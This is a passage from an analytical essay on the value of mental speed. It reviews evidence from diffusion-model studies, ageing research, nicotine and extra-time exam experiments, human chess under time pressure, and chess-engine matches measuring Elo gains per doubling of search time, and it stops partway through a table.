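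Many researchers therefore call drift rate "mental speed", but raising it differs from speeding up the whole process. If the whole process, including its noise, ran k times as fast, the running total would follow the same path to the same boundary in 1/k of the time, so the person would give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Raising only the drift rate makes people more accurate as well as faster.

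In the harder of two conditions in a very large online study by von Krause and Radev (2022), the average drift rate (v) was 1.58 and the average boundary separation (a) was 1.91. For these values, the formulas give 95.3% accuracy and a decision time of 0.55 seconds. Doubling the speed of everything would halve the time to 0.27 seconds and leave accuracy unchanged. Doubling the drift rate alone would cut the time to 0.30 seconds and raise accuracy to 99.8%.

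A uniformly faster person could also use the saved time to be more careful. If the person in this example were twice as fast and moved the boundaries apart until decisions again took 0.55 seconds, accuracy would rise to 99.6%. In this model, extra speed can make up for noise only if the drift rate is positive, meaning that the person's reading of the evidence favors the correct answer on average. With a drift rate of zero, accuracy is 50% however long the person waits. With a negative drift rate, where the person misreads the evidence, waiting longer makes a wrong answer more likely.

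Researchers fix the amount of noise when they fit the model to data, so a uniform fourfold speedup appears as a doubled drift rate and a halved boundary separation. Some evidence supports this pattern. In the experiment with university students, better reasoners had narrower boundaries (a correlation of −0.48) as well as higher drift rates. However, Schubert and colleagues also describe two later experiments in which only drift rate was consistently related to intelligence.

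*The diffusion model's drift rate parameter primarily reflects efficiency, rather than speed* (Weigard, Molloy and colleagues, 2026) examines the question with a related model, in which each answer has its own accumulator and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. The average of the two accumulators' rates measures overall speed, and the difference between them measures efficiency, or how well the person picks out relevant information. If one person's accumulators run at 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, and another's at 4 and 2, the second person is faster but equally efficient.

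Weigard and colleagues fitted both models to memory-task data from about 1,070 young adults and more than 9,000 children aged nine and ten, and to data from 226 adults on the asterisk task. Drift rate correlated at 0.59 to 0.89 with efficiency and at only 0.14 to 0.35 with speed. In the two larger samples, efficiency accounted for 5 to 21% of the variation in overall cognitive scores, and speed for less than 1%.

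This is strong evidence that drift rate measures the quality of processing more than its speed, but weaker evidence about uniform speedups. The second model also takes its scale from its noise, so a person who did everything faster would appear in it mainly as someone with lower thresholds. The analysis of cognitive scores covered only the two rate-based measures, not thresholds.

The diffusion model also casts doubt on Hick's law as a measure of thinking speed. In an experiment in Schubert's thesis, 40 people did a Hick task with two and then four alternatives. Going from two to four changed the non-decision time considerably but hardly affected the drift rate. The extra time each doubling adds may therefore go into perceiving the signal and preparing the movement.

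### Ageing

Salthouse based his theory of cognitive ageing on the fact that older people are slower and do worse on reasoning tests. Der and Deary's figures seem at first to support it well. Among the 30-year-olds, each additional 100 milliseconds of four-choice reaction time went with about six fewer correct answers out of 65. The 69-year-olds were 190 milliseconds slower than the 30-year-olds, so at that rate they should have averaged 11.6 fewer correct answers, and they averaged 11 fewer.

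The match may be a coincidence. The two groups were born almost 40 years apart and had different schooling, and the older group's thinking may not have slowed as much as their reactions. Von Krause and Radev applied the diffusion model to 1.2 million people aged 10 to 80 who had taken an implicit association test, a timed sorting task, online. Average reaction times were shortest at about age 20 and rose after that, but drift rate rose until about 30, stayed roughly level until 60 and then declined. Between 20 and 60, people took longer because they became more cautious and perceiving and moving took more time.

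Other studies don't find quite the same plateau. In *Do Non-Decision Times Mediate the Association between Age and Intelligence* (2020), drift rate combined across tasks rose until about age 30 and then fell steadily until about 60, though in most individual tasks it had no simple correlation with age. *Age-related processes impacting cognitive processing speed across an older adult cohort* (2026) reports that drift rate declined slightly with age in two of three tasks (correlations of about −0.2), while non-decision time rose with age in all three (correlations of 0.33 to 0.39).

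The evidence that perception and movement slow with age is thus more consistent than the evidence that thinking does. Faster thinking would do little to shorten the time it takes to press a button, so the decline in test scores with age is weaker evidence about the value of serial speed than it seems from the raw reaction times.

### Working memory, attention and shared causes

Intelligence may depend more on working memory, which is how much a person can keep in mind, than on how fast they process information. For *Faster, smarter?*, Redick, Unsworth and colleagues (2012) gave 150 adults aged 18 to 30 tests of working memory, processing speed and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. In the working memory tests, people had to remember a series of letters or positions while judging sums, sentences or patterns between items. In the speed tests, they had 30 seconds a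 page to mark pairs of letter strings, numbers or shapes as the same or different.

Working memory accounted for 27% of the variation in fluid intelligence and speed for a separate 18%. The two were unrelated, with all nine correlations between their tests lying between 0 and 0.05. This counts against the idea that slow people reason badly because early results fade before they can use them. If that were so, slower people should also have had worse working memories, at least if they forgot at the same rate as everyone else. The 18% may be too high, because all the intelligence tests had time limits of about five minutes a part, which Redick and colleagues suggest could explain some of the link between speed and intelligence.

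The results vary with the choice of tests. Mashburn et al. (2023) describe data in which working memory predicted fluid intelligence strongly and processing speed did not. They note that Frischkorn and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2019 using average reaction times.

Attention could also explain why inspection time correlates with intelligence. The lines appear so briefly that anyone whose mind wanders will miss them. Tsukahara et al. (2025) combined experiments with correlational data and found that the ability to control attention statistically explained the link between inspection time and fluid intelligence. Inspection time had seemed a cleaner measure of speed than reaction time because it needs no quick response. But Anderson notes that critics had already questioned it, arguing that people can use different strategies on the task and that choosing a good one may explain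 its link to IQ.

Speed and intelligence might also correlate because both depend on some other property of the brain. Sheppard and Vernon found that the correlation is largely due to shared genetic influences. The same genes could affect, for example, the condition of the white matter that connects brain regions, which studies have linked to both processing speed and intelligence. A brain with better connections might be faster and also combine information better. Running an existing mind on faster hardware would speed it up without improving how it combines information.

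### The reply from speed theorists

Defenders of the theory say that a single reaction task is a poor measure of mental speed, just as a single puzzle is a poor measure of intelligence. Schubert et al. (2022) put the variation shared by speed and intelligence at up to 10% in typical studies, but at 20 to 50% when researchers combine a broad range of reaction tasks. Averaging over many tasks cancels out what is specific to each one, and what remains correlates more strongly with g. The tasks need no knowledge and almost everyone gets them right, so it is remarkable that they predict so much of a person's score on difficult problems.

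Brain recordings might settle whether this common element is speed. Electrodes on the scalp pick up waves after a stimulus, and earlier waves can mean faster processing even in someone who is cautious about pressing the button. Results so far are mixed. Schubert and colleagues describe a review of 23 studies, with more than 2,400 participants, that found no consistent relation between the timing of these waves and intelligence. They point out that most of those studies used tasks in which reaction time doesn't predict intelligence either. In their own experiment, which used standard reaction tasks, wave timing and reaction times all reflected a common factor related to general intelligence, but the experiment had only 40 participants.

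The strongest claim in this tradition is the title of a manuscript in Schubert's thesis, "General intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing". The term "higher-order" excludes the speed of perception and of simple responses, which is a partial concession to critics. Schubert also writes in the thesis that an average correlation of −0.24 can't justify treating mental speed as the only basis of intelligence.

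In Anderson's theory, basic processing speed determines how complex a method a person can carry out. If this is right, a faster mind could solve kinds of problems that a slower one can't, as well as solving the same ones sooner. But he argues that this speed stays the same throughout childhood, while executive functioning develops. Executive functioning covers the processes that control attention, hold information in mind and suppress wrong responses. In one of his experiments, 11-year-olds were faster than seven-year-olds only when the task made it hard to choose the response. In another, inspection time was more closely related to children's IQ, which compares them with others of the same age, while reaction time was more closely related to their mental age.

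Anderson admits that no task measures only speed or only control, and other psychologists think basic speed increases as children grow. If Anderson is right, the improvement between ages 7 and 11, which is far larger than most differences between children of the same age, happens without any increase in basic speed.

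## Experiments that give people more speed or more time

In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) gave people nicotine to test whether making them faster would raise their intelligence test scores. Other researchers have instead given people more time on exams or less time for games of chess.

### Speeding people up with nicotine

Forty-seven people each did the tests both on nicotine, absorbed through the skin, and on a placebo. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. The researchers measured speed with the Sternberg task, in which a person memorises a short list, sees a single item and presses a button to show whether it was on the list. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the P3, a brain wave that appears about a third of a second or more after a signal. An earlier P3 suggests that the brain finished evaluating the item sooner, regardless of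 how long the finger then took to move.

A conference abstract on the experiment, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues' *Faster equals smarter*, contains these results:

| Measure | F(1, 43) | p | Effect size (ω²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | 5.29 | 0.026 | 0.08 |
| Delay before the P3 | 7.32 | 0.010 | 0.12 |
| Intelligence test score | 3.25 | 0.078 | 0.05 |

Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if nicotine did nothing, and ω² estimates the share of variation that nicotine accounts for. Nicotine shortened reaction times and made the P3 occur earlier. The change in intelligence scores was not significant at the usual threshold of p = 0.05. Schubert and colleagues concluded that the results contradict theories in which faster processing causes higher intelligence.

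That conclusion is too strong, because the speedup was tiny. The F value for reaction time implies that the average change was about 0.34 times the standard deviation of the individual changes (√5.29 / √47). If two measurements of the same person correlate at 0.8, that is about 0.21 times the standard deviation between people. For Der and Deary's 30-year-olds, whose reaction times had a standard deviation of 72 milliseconds, the change would be about 15 milliseconds, a speedup factor of 1.03.

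If speed caused the whole correlation of −0.44 between reaction time and test scores in that group, nicotine should have raised IQ by about 1.4 points. On the same assumption about repeated measurements, an experiment with 47 people had only about a one in six chance of detecting such a gain. An 80% chance would have required roughly 350 people.

The measured change in intelligence comes to about 2.5 IQ points, with a margin of error of 2.8, but the F value doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. If they rose, the speed theory's prediction of 1.4 points is well within the margin of error. If they fell, the result counts against the theory. Either way, the experiment excludes only effects much larger than such a small speedup should produce.

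Nicotine may also have effects besides speeding people up. *Effects of nicotine on perceptual speed* (Stough, Mangan and colleagues, 1995) found that a cigarette containing 0.8 milligrams of nicotine shortened inspection time, compared with both sham smoking and no smoking. But the psychologist Signe Vangkilde found that nicotine slowed visual processing in non-smokers from about 70 elements a second to 55 (Science Norway, *Nicotine worsens processing ability*). She argues that earlier studies gave a distorted picture because they asked people to answer as quickly as possible. A drug could make people more ready to press a button without making them think faster. The earlier P3 in the Sternberg task is some evidence that nicotine did more than make people readier to respond.

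### Extra time on exams

Examiners can easily give people twice as long to think, although no known drug doubles the speed of thought. *Effect of Extra Time on GRE Quantitative and Verbal Scores* (Hessinger, Bridgeman and Cline, 2003) reports an experiment by the Educational Testing Service, which makes the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an admission test for American graduate schools. Besides the real exam, 15,948 people took an additional verbal or quantitative test. Some had the standard limit of 30 minutes for the verbal test or 45 for the quantitative one, and others had one and a half times as long. The extra time added about seven points on each 200–800 scale.

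One standard deviation on such a scale is between 100 and 150 points, so seven points is 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations, or about one IQ point. That gain would move a candidate from the 50th percentile to the 52nd or 53rd. An earlier paper, *Effect of Increased Test-Taking Time on Test Scores* (Wild and Durso, 1979), compared 20-minute and 30-minute GRE sections at about 550 test centres and also found small gains.

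If every doubling of time added the same amount, the GRE result would imply a gain of 12 GRE points per doubling and 40 for ten times as long. Those 40 points are equivalent to only four to six IQ points, whereas the extrapolations from reaction times gave 44 or 114 IQ points for a tenfold speedup. Even the GRE estimate is probably too high, because most candidates given ten times as long would finish long before the end.

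Mandinach, Bridgeman and colleagues (2005), in *The Impact of Extended Time on SAT Test Performance*, recorded how students used extra time. They randomly assigned 1,929 high-school students to different time limits for SAT sections. The standard limit was 30 minutes a section, and some students had a fixed 45 minutes. Others had three hours for either four sections or three (double time), and could divide the time as they liked. The researchers offered prizes for good scores and excluded students who admitted to making little effort.

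In maths, the fixed 45 minutes raised the scores of middling students without learning disabilities by about 43 SAT points, which is 0.39 standard deviations or about six IQ points. The weakest students gained nothing, averaging 15.2 raw points with standard time and 14.9 with 45 minutes. Of the maths comparisons within each ability group, only the gain for middling students was statistically significant. Gains on the verbal sections were smaller, at about 29 points for middling students and 18 for strong ones.

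Middling and strong students given double time scored lower than those given a fixed 45 minutes. But students with double time used little of the extra time. They spent an average of 109 minutes on three sections, or 36 minutes each, which is only 1.2 times the standard limit. The result is therefore weak evidence about what twice as much thinking would do. Students with a fixed 45 minutes may have done better because they couldn't move on early and so went back to questions they had skipped.

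Mandinach and colleagues describe other evidence that people need a reason to use extra time. Huesman and Frisbie (2000) found that schoolchildren told to work carefully and take their time scored higher with a longer time limit, but those told to work at their normal rate did not. A person who thought faster would think more in every minute without having to choose to keep working.

Mandinach and colleagues attribute the weakest students' results to a lack of effective methods for solving the problems. In the terms of the first section, these students lacked the right representation, and extra time did not make up for it.

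The GRE results are less clear on this point, because weaker candidates gained slightly more than others from extra time on the quantitative test. The design of the exams may explain the difference. By then the GRE was a computerised adaptive test, which gives easier questions to people who have been getting answers wrong, so a weak candidate would see more questions that were difficult but manageable. On the SAT everyone had the same questions, and the ones weak students left unanswered were mostly too hard for them.

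### Tight and generous limits

Exams differ in speededness, the extent to which a score depends on working fast as well as on being right. *Extra time in assessments* (Cuff, Keys and colleagues, 2025), written for England's exam regulator, Ofqual, reviewed 37 studies of extra time. Most found some benefit, but its size varied with how tight the original limit was. In two of the studies that found no benefit, most pupils had answered every question within the standard time.

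At the other extreme, Lewandowski and colleagues set time limits so strict that even students with extra time had to hurry. Under these limits, students without disabilities gained more from the extra time than those with learning disabilities or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. In other studies, students with learning disabilities gained more, often because students without disabilities could already finish without extra time. The same extra time can therefore help two people by different amounts, depending on how much of the test each would otherwise leave unfinished.

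The effect also depends on the kind of question. Kellogg, Hopko and Ashcraft (1999) gave students only 70% of the average time needed to finish a maths test. Removing the limit didn't change their error rates in simple arithmetic or complex algebra, but it reduced errors on other complex problems. Brown, Reichel and Quinlan (2011) gave teenagers with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder 60% more time on a reading test, which improved their comprehension scores considerably and their vocabulary scores only a little. The small gain in vocabulary makes sense, because someone who doesn't know what a word means is unlikely to work it out by thinking for longer.

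Cuff and colleagues found nine studies that offered unlimited time, which is the closest exams come to a very large speedup. In one, Alster (1997) tested university students on algebra both with a 12-minute limit and with no limit, in random order. Without the limit, students with learning disabilities scored about as well as other students did in 12 minutes, while the other students barely improved. A few studies found that extra time lowered scores, possibly because people changed right answers to wrong ones while checking.

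Essays leave more room for improvement because a writer can always revise. In *Effects of Applying Different Time Limits to a Proposed GRE Writing Test*, about 300 prospective graduate students each wrote one essay in 40 minutes and another in 60. The 60-minute essays were significantly better on average. Self-described slow writers gained no more than fast ones, so the benefit didn't come only from letting slow people finish.

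### Time limits and what reasoning tests measure

The gains above are in test scores, and changing the time limit can also change which abilities a score reflects. *Process differences as a function of test modifications* (Tatel, Tidler and Ackerman, 2022) examined this for Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices. Each question shows a grid of patterns with one missing, and the person has to work out the rule and choose the missing pattern. The standard version allows 40 minutes for 36 questions, or 67 seconds each, but many researchers use shorter limits to save time.

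Tatel and colleagues combined 142 studies with 26,848 participants and compared how strongly Raven's scores correlated with other abilities under different limits.

| Other ability | More time than standard, or no limit | Standard time | Less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial visualisation | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Perceptual speed with a memory load | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Working memory | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
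| Fluid intelligence on other tests | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 |

Under time pressure, the test depended more on visualising shapes and on quick tasks such as matching digits to symbols. Tatel and colleagues suggest that people in a hurry rely on the surface features of the patterns. The estimates are uncertain. The 0.17 comes from only two studies, and the plausible range for the 0.70 is 0.31 to 0.89. The test's correlation with other tests of fluid intelligence hardly changed, so under time pressure the test seems to measure reasoning about as well as before, while also measuring more of other abilities.

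*How Speededness of a Reasoning Test and the Complexity of Mental Speed Tasks* (Borter, Schlegel and Troche, 2023), a University of Bern study, separated the effect of the time limit from reasoning in a single test. The 200 participants took a reasoning test with four parts of three or four minutes each, which left 12 seconds a question in the part with the tightest limit. They also did a Hick task with one, two and four alternatives.

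The researchers then statistically separated reasoning from the effect of the time limit. They assumed that reasoning affects every question equally, while the time limit increasingly affects the questions near the end, which slower people don't reach. The correlation between reasoning and reaction time was −0.42 before the separation and −0.32 after it. Speed therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in reasoning before and 10% after, so the time limit explains only part of the link.

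Borter and colleagues also divided reaction time into basic speed, which stays the same however many alternatives there are, and a part that grows with the number of alternatives. Basic speed was unrelated to corrected reasoning (−0.07), while the growing part correlated with it at −0.48. The effect of the time limit correlated with basic speed at −0.29, but was unrelated to the growing part (−0.02). Much of the apparent advantage of basic speed may therefore come from reaching the last questions.

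This method doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, because people also get tired and learn the rules behind the puzzles as the test goes on. In 2002, Wilhelm and Schulze made a direct comparison by giving 367 people both timed and untimed reasoning tests. They also found that speed was related to both kinds of reasoning, but more closely to timed reasoning.

### Chess players with less time

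Chess players rarely run out of useful things to consider, so chess avoids one problem with exams. Psychologists have mostly used fast games to study whether skill comes from recognising familiar patterns, which is quick, or from searching through possible moves, which is slow.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used results from blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. He reasoned that if fast processes account for much of chess skill, people who do well at blitz should also have high overall ratings. This is a good way to study what makes one player better than another, but it doesn't measure how much extra time improves a player's chess. If five-minute limits lowered every player's rating by exactly 300 points, blitz and overall ratings would still correlate perfectly.

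Garry Kasparov's simultaneous exhibitions give a rough estimate of how much strength one player loses with less time to think. As world champion, he played national teams of four to eight strong players at once, so he had roughly a quarter to an eighth of the usual time for each move. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) found that he played only slightly below his tournament strength and concluded that recognition matters more than search. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* later reported that his median performance was 2682 with four more matches included.

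Kasparov's performance fell by about 100 rating points, or 33 to 50 for each halving of his time. ARating drop of that size would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth. His results also varied widely, with the middle half spanning 204 points. Against four Israeli players with an average rating just over 2600, he won six games and drew two, a better score than his rating of just over 2800 predicted even for normal games. The Independent's *Games* column suggested that his opponents found him intimidating. If so, the exhibitions understate the effect of having less time.

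### Blunders in rapid games

Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a larger set of games, from six editions of a Monaco tournament where top grandmasters played rapid games, averaging less than 30 seconds a move. They compared these with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A chess program counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one available. Players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid games. They made 7.63 in other Monaco games where they could not see the board, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

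Chabris and Hearst considered the effect of speed substantial and took it as evidence that search matters. Gobet replied that a 36.5% increase in blunders is small when players have less than a sixth of the time. He argued that such a large cut in time should have produced many more blunders if search were the key to skill.

In a search with ideal alpha-beta pruning, examining a sixth as many positions reduces the depth by only one move. This weakens Gobet's argument, because a player who relies on search should then show a modest loss, just as one who relies on recognition would.

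The blunder rates can also be roughly converted into rating points. In a 40-move game, a rapid player would make about 0.07 extra blunders, or one every 14 games. If each blunder lowers the player's score by between half a point and a whole point, the player performs 25 to 50 Elo points below an equal opponent with full time. Dividing by the 2.6 halvings of time between the two limits gives 10 to 20 Elo points per halving. The true figure is probably higher, since Gobet points out that the program detected only gross errors, while top players may lose more games by accumulating small ones.

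### Faster games and stronger players

Amateur games online show much larger effects. In some tournaments on the chess site Lichess, players can halve their own time before a game starts. *Fair time handicaps* analyzes tens of thousands of games in which only the stronger player did so. The table compares the results with Kasparov's.

| Games | Reduction in time | Loss in Elo points | Loss per halving |
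|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, 1 minute for the game | half | 293 | 293 |
| Lichess, 3 minutes | half | 168 | 168 |
| Lichess, 5 minutes | half | 155 | 155 |
| Kasparov's exhibitions | a quarter to an eighth of normal | about 100 | 33 to 50 |

Extra time seems to help chess players less the more time they already have. Doubling a Lichess player's time from 30 seconds to a minute adds nearly 300 rating points, while doubling the time in a tournament-speed game might add 50. But these figures come from very different players and rating pools, and players in one-minute games spend much of their time moving the pieces. Lichess players also choose when to halve their time, and may do so when they expect an easy game.

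The analyst tried the handicaps in a tournament of 20 games among five friends. In the most unequal pairing, a player rated 2217 had about one minute and an opponent rated 1969 had four minutes, with two seconds added per move for each. The higher-rated players scored 10½ points out of 20, so the handicaps made the games about even. A fourfold difference in time made up for about 250 rating points, at least among players of this strength and at this speed.

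Extra time may not make up for much larger differences in skill. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who studied chess players' thinking in the 1940s, wrote that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after 15 minutes, which is 180 times as long. De Groot also found that world-class players didn't consider many more moves than weaker experts, but turned to the promising ones much sooner. In the terms used here, Euwe had a better representation of chess, and a large speedup would not have given the amateur that representation within 15 minutes.

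Time still matters to the best players. *The effects of time pressure on chess skill* (Van Harreveld et al., 2007) tested the idea that strong players depend more on fast processes than weak players do, which would protect them when time is short. It found instead that differences in rating predicted results less well as time limits tightened, so strong players must have lost part of their advantage. One reason may be that weak players blunder often even in slow games, so they have less to lose from hurrying. A good representation may then make extra time more useful, because it helps a player know which moves deserve attention.

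### Correspondence chess

In correspondence chess, players send each other their moves and may have days to consider each one. The AI researcher Ege Erdil and the essayist Gwern Branwen disagreed online about how 1990s chess programs would have compared with people at this pace. They were discussing a claim that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people.

Erdil offered the chess programs of 1997 as a counterexample. The supercomputer Deep Blue was about as strong as Kasparov, while programs on ordinary computers were rated 2400 to 2500. Erdil argued that one of the ordinary programs could have matched the best humans if it had orders of magnitude more time than they did, which would have made it a superhuman player that was slower than a human.

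Gwern replied that extra time helped people more than programs, so programs had a chance only in fast games. A correspondence player could follow the most important lines very deeply and ignore the rest, while a program that examined nearly everything faced exponentially more continuations the deeper it searched. Gwern also doubted that a home computer with perhaps 16 megabytes of memory could have made use of unlimited time.

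The two positions are mostly compatible, as another participant pointed out. Erdil gave extra time only to the program, while Gwern gave it to both sides. But they disagreed about whether a very slow program on a home computer would eventually have surpassed Deep Blue.

The formula for search depth shows how Gwern could be right. If a program's search grows about sixfold with each extra move of depth, a hundred times as much time lets it search 2.6 moves deeper. A person whose more selective search only doubles with each move would gain 6.6 moves. But nobody in the discussion had measurements of how human strength rises with days of analysis, so the size of the advantage is a guess. Correspondence players can also consult books, keep notes and try out moves on a board. Some of their improvement comes from these aids, which a player who merely thought faster at a tournament would not have.

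### Problems that take months

Exam questions have to fit the time available, which limits what exams can show about speed. The SAT allowed 30 minutes for 25 maths questions, or 72 seconds each. Once a candidate has answered and checked them all, more time no longer raises the score, however much extra thought would help on a longer problem.

Tatel and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with mental arithmetic. Most adults remember the answers to single-digit multiplications, so a test of these mainly measures how fast they can write. In an early experiment, people took six or seven minutes to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, and ten minutes or more to multiply two four-digit numbers. These problems demand more memory and planning, but a ten-minute test has room for only one of them. Tatel and colleagues also cite a 1928 comparison with running. The fastest runner over 100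 metres is usually not the fastest over 10,000, though runners in both races try to run as fast as possible.

For this reason, we can infer little from a flat curve on the GRE about a proof or research project that takes half a year. People with months to work can also do things an exam rules out, such as reading about a new method, or trying an approach for a week and abandoning it. The weak SAT students gained nothing from 15 more minutes because they didn't know how to solve the problems. Many of them could have learned in six months. A mind running fast enough could do six months of thinking during a single exam, though it would need to teach itself or have the textbooks at hand.

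None of the exam or chess experiments gives people time on that scale. A student with unlimited time for a 12-minute algebra test is still working on problems chosen because most students could solve them quickly. Studies of human experts on research tasks come closer, though they usually last only hours.

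## How much chess and Go programs gain from faster processing

Anyone with a computer can measure how much a chess program gains from extra speed. The usual experiment is a match between two copies of the same program, one of which gets twice as much time per move or may examine twice as many positions (nodes). Both copies use the same evaluation function, which judges a position without looking further ahead, so any difference in their results comes from the extra search. A tester can repeat the match thousands of times.

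Most of these experiments vary time instead of speed, but a comparison of two versions of the chess program Komodo suggests that time and speed are interchangeable. Larry Kaufman, a Komodo developer, described it in the TalkChess forum discussion *Elo points gain from doubling time*. The 64-bit version ran almost exactly twice as fast as the 32-bit version and was otherwise identical. On CCRL's rating lists, the faster version was about 90 Elo points stronger in fast games and 71 points stronger at 40 minutes for 40 moves. Kai Laskos, another forum member, had worked out a formula from matches in which one side had twice the time, and it predicted gains of 98 and 62 points.

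### Komodo with 256 times as much time

In the 1980s Ken Thompson matched copies of his chess machine Belle that searched to different fixed depths, and thought the gains from extra depth were levelling off. A reader commenting on *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) suspects that Thompson mistook a logarithmic curve for one approaching a limit. On a logarithmic curve, every doubling of speed adds the same number of rating points, but a graph of strength against speed still keeps getting flatter.

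*Doubling of time control* (2016), by Andreas Strangmüller, posting as fastgm, gives clearer evidence. He set the program Komodo 9.3 against itself from 1,500 opening positions, playing each twice with the colours reversed. In the first match, one copy had 10 seconds for the whole game and the other had 20, plus a small addition for each move. He doubled both limits for each of the next seven matches, the last of which took about 5,700 hours of computation. The table gives the results for the copy with more time, as listed in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*.

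| Seconds per game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 against 10 | 45.0% | 49.2% | 5.8% | 144 |
| 40 against 20 | 41.3% | 54.0% | 4.7% | 133 |
| 80 against 40 | 36.7% | 57.9% | 5.4% | 112 |
| 160 against 80 | 32.7% | 63.0% | 4.3% | 101 |
| 320 against 160 | 30.5% | 65.3% | 4.2% | 93 |
| 640 against 320 | 25.2% | 70.5% | 4.4% | 73 |
| 1,280 against 640 | 21.8% | 73.2% | 5.1% | 59 |
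| 2,560 against 1,280 | 19.0% | 76.6% | 4.4% | 51 |

In the first match the copy with more time scored 0.4497 + 0.4920/2 = 0.6957. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference then gives

400 × log₁₀(0.6957 / 0.3043) = 400 × 0.359 = 144

The eight doublings multiplied the time per move by 256 and added 766 points in total. The last doubling, from about 25 to 50 seconds a move, added only a third as many points as the first. That last gain is close to the 33 to 50 points that Kasparov lost for each halving of his time.

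Strangmüller recorded search depths, and in every match the copy with twice the time searched about two moves deeper, as the formula for search depth predicts if the effective branching factor is about 1.4. Each extra move of depth was worth about 73 Elo in the fastest match but only about 27 in the slowest.

### Where the program starts on the curve

The value of a doubling depends heavily on how much the program could already search. Hippke measured this for Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, over a wider range. He started from about 17.5 million positions a move and halved the limit 12 times. Single steps ranged from 335 Elo at the bottom to 14 at the top, but they were noisy, partly because some matches had only 100 games. Averages over four doublings are steadier:

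| Positions examined per move | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 225 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 101 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 24 |

Hippke had expected about 70 points per doubling, the figure usually quoted on chess forums. This is roughly right only in the middle of the range, and where the middle falls depends on the program. Houdini 3 still gained 70 points per doubling at four million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 had dropped below that at around one million. In *Experiments* (about 2018), Ed Schröder found that Stockfish 9 gained 109 points per doubling with 15 seconds for 40 moves and 45 points with 20 minutes, though he played only 100 games at the longer limit.

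In tests of very small speedups, Stockfish's developers found that each 1% of extra speed added 2.10 Elo in games of 10 seconds a side and 1.43 Elo in games of a minute a side. They don't say which version they tested, but the test seems to date from early 2020, around Stockfish 11. If these rates held throughout a doubling of speed, the total gain would be 100 ln 2 (about 69.3) times as large, or 146 Elo at the shorter time limit and 99 Elo at the longer one.

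The rates don't hold over a large speedup, because further speedups add less as the program gets faster. In another of the developers' tests, eight times as much time in one-minute games added 218 Elo, or 73 per doubling. Extrapolating from the 1% figure would have predicted about 297 Elo. Newer versions also gain less. With 20% more time in five-second games, Stockfish 7 (2016) gained 38 points and Stockfish 15 (2022) gained 25. In August 2023 the developers switched off an optimisation in a development version, which cut its speed from 1.29 to 0.70 million positions a second. The program lost about 68 points, or 76 per doubling.

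Some of the decline may come from giving a program more speed without more memory. Chess programs store positions they have already examined in a table, and a longer search fills it. Stockfish 15.1 played about as well with a 16-megabyte table as with a larger one in one-minute games, but was about 21 points weaker with the smaller table in four-minute games. Strangmüller kept Komodo's table at 128 megabytes throughout, so his slowest matches may slightly understate the gain from a faster computer with more memory.

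*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) found that, across chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points, or 73 per doubling. Variation in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. Deep Blue's engineers had expected a similar gain of 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. But programmers' methods also improved over this period, so the historical figure combines the effects of speed and representation. Matches between identical copies of a program running at different speeds avoid this problem.

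### Draws and diminishing returns

The first reply to Strangmüller's results was that they exposed a flaw in the Elo system. Dann Corbit argued that a program with an hour to think obviously chooses better moves than one with a second, and that more draws probably mean more careful chess. Most chess games end in a draw when both sides play well, and a draw doesn't show which side is better.

In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, chess programmer H. G. Muller compared two hypothetical matches. In the first, the stronger side wins 9.9% of games, draws 90% and loses 0.1%. In the second, it wins 10.9%, draws 88% and loses 1.1%. The stronger side scores 54.9% in both, a lead of about 34 Elo, but the weaker side wins 11 times as often in the second. Sven Schüle objected that the matches differ in only 20 games out of 1,000, and that a ratio between such rare events means little. Don Dailey,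 Komodo's original author, added that a player who can score only 55% has earned the corresponding rating, however superior that player may be in some other sense.

One way to test the argument is to calculate Elo from wins and losses alone. For Komodo's first doubling, this gives 400 × log₁₀(44.97 / 5.83), or 355 Elo. Adam Hair, in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, did the same for a weaker program, Gaviota, with fixed numbers of positions per move.

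| Program and starting point | Gain per doubling with draws | Gain per doubling without draws |
|---|---|---|
| Gaviota, 2,000 positions a move | 194 | 265 |
| Gaviota, 128,000 positions a move | 124 | 245 |
| Komodo 9.3, 10 seconds a game | 144 | 355 |
| Komodo 9.3, 1,280 seconds a game | 51 | 254 |

Hair concluded that the decline was an artefact, and his data for Gaviota support him. Its gain fell by 36% when draws were counted but by only 8% when they were excluded. Komodo's gain fell by 65% with draws and still fell by 28% without them. Only about 130 of the 3,000 games in the last match were losses, so that match's figure has a margin of error of about 33 points, which is too small to explain a fall of 101. Komodo was searching far more positions than Gaviota, and diminishing returns may be real only at that level.

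Another way is to start games from positions that already favour one side, so that fewer are drawn. Stockfish's developers set Stockfish 14 (2021) against Stockfish 17 (2024) and gave the older version up to eight times as much time. They used both balanced and unbalanced openings, and played each opening twice with the colours reversed. Besides Elo, they calculated a score that compares how many of these pairs each version won, ignoring tied pairs. Its values can be compared with each other but not with Elo, which uses a different scale.

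| Openings | Base time per game | Elo per doubling | Pair score per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
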